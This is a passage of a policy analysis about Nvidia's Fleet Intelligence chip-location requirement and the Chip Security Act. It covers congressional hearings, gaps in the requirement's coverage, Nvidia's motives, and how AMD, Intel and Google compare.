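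### The hearing and the defence bill

House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors on December 1, according to Mollman. Two days later he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where Scott told him that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" and demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

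In his written statement, Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with government. He did not mention the Chip Security Act. He also said he had only recently come to see "NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" clearly. That remark fits the change in the company's public position, though it may not explain it.

Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had lobbied against his bill the year before and asked whether he was now saying he supported it. Huang replied that he didn't recall the comment. Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that officials could tell which country it went to. Her proposal would go much further than a requirement for one class of customer.

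Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to include the three chip bills in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Nvidia's requirement had been public for three days and evidently hadn't persuaded him that a law was unnecessary.

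As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, and congressional negotiators were expected to publish the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law unless the negotiators removed it.

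Nvidia was therefore too late if it hoped to stop the bill. The bill's sponsors had already gone through a committee vote and months of negotiation, so giving up would have spared them almost no work. But Nvidia could still influence the regulations. If the president signed the June text on December 20, 2026, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress its first report by mid-July 2027, propose regulations by mid-September and issue a final rule by December 20, 2027. A year of experience with Fleet Intelligence could help persuade the department to accept Nvidia's software as one of the approved methods.

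Nvidia may also want to avoid the stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would be a form of remote disabling, which Nvidia has opposed much more firmly than location reports. Foster's campaign is still in its early stages, when voluntary measures are more likely to work.

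### What the requirement leaves out

American neoclouds don't have to enrol, even for GPUs they run abroad, and neither do Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which aren't neoclouds. Nvidia's requirement therefore falls mainly on foreign customers that Washington is less inclined to trust, as BIS's November rule does.

American companies can smuggle chips too. Hao Global, the company in the plea deal that Epoch AI counts among its best-established cases, was a Texas business. It also wasn't a neocloud, which shows another gap. Universities, banks, manufacturers and government agencies outside the United States can buy GPUs without enrolling, and so can a trading company that claims to be buying for one of them.

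The requirement covers identity and location but not usage, and this omission is useful evidence of why Nvidia acted. By June 2026 the bill no longer mentioned workload verification, though the Commerce Department could still study it under a general clause. Nvidia acted on location, where Congress kept up the pressure, but did nothing comparable on usage once that pressure had eased.

Customers' stronger objections to usage reports could also explain the difference, as could the less mature technology for producing them. But location reports met objections too, in China and from Nvidia's trade association, and Nvidia went ahead with them once it was under enough pressure in Washington.

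Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to enrol or later deletes its credentials. Nvidia could stop supplying new GPUs, withhold support or do nothing. If it does nothing, the requirement will resemble Responsible Care, whose members could ignore its codes without losing anything. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that customers will mostly produce the evidence when an auditor asks.

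### Whether Nvidia built the tool for its customers

Fleet Intelligence may instead have been mainly a product for data centre operators that later proved useful in Washington. Nvidia presented it that way in December 2025, and one of its early users was Lambda, an American neocloud with no reason to fear the Southeast Asian rules.

This explanation fits most of the software well. Health alerts do little to help a smuggling investigator, and Nvidia would probably have wanted to offer them even if the Chip Security Act had never been proposed.

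Customer demand doesn't explain the delay-based location check well. An operator already knows which building its servers are in, so measuring how long a chip takes to answer Nvidia's servers is useful mainly to someone who doubts what the operator says. A bank renting GPUs might have such doubts, but in 2025 the people publicly asking for location checks were officials and members of Congress.

Nvidia was demonstrating the software within months of the bill's introduction, so it may have built the software in response. But the software may also have begun earlier as a monitoring project. A few engineers had built the H100 prototype's location check in weeks, so Nvidia could easily have added one to a nearly finished tool.

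Both explanations are probably partly right. Nvidia most likely built a monitoring service that customers wanted, added a location check that Washington wanted, and made the service compulsory when it needed to show Congress that it was acting. Nvidia's internal planning documents could show whether the location check was in the original specification, if the company published them or Scott's committee obtained them. For now, the service's growth to 100,000 GPUs before the November 30 announcement modestly supports the customer-first explanation, since many of the GPUs' owners had no obligation to enrol.

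### AMD, Intel and Google

AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, sells AI chips under the same export rules, and the Chip Security Act would cover its data-centre GPUs too. As far as public reporting shows, AMD has not announced a service like Fleet Intelligence or a similar condition of sale.

AMD did not promote location-verified chips to Malaysian buyers while Nvidia was dealing with the Megaspeed reports, which suggests that better access to licences is not enough to justify a location check. AMD may have expected little reward from BIS, or found the cost too high for a company with fewer sales. It also has less need to show that its chips aren't being smuggled, because every chip in Epoch AI's tables of smuggling cases is Nvidia's.

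AMD could also have avoided the bill's requirements without building anything if Nvidia's measures had persuaded Congress to drop it. Such free-riding weakens industry programmes, but it matters less here because Nvidia, as the largest seller, has enough at stake to act alone. A law would end AMD's advantage, which gives Nvidia another reason to accept one now that it already has the software.

Intel, which has less at stake in AI accelerators, abandoned On Demand and its usage meter in November 2025, just before Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. On Demand had to bring in revenue, but Fleet Intelligence is free, so it doesn't need to pay for itself in the same way.

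Google reportedly tracked its own AI chips before any law required it, so it could probably comply with the June text by confirming that they were all accounted for. It would have little reason to add a check for anyone else's benefit unless it sold many chips to foreign operators.

The bill might not make AMD build a location check either. Suppose AMD had 50 foreign customer sites and could satisfy the Commerce Department by inspecting each twice a year at $20,000 a visit (invented figures). It would spend $8 million over four years, less than the lowest estimate of $11 million for the landmark servers and firmware. With 500 sites, the inspections would cost $80 million and software would be cheaper. If the final law keeps the inspection option, Nvidia may therefore make chips that report their own location standard while its smaller competitors rely on inspections.
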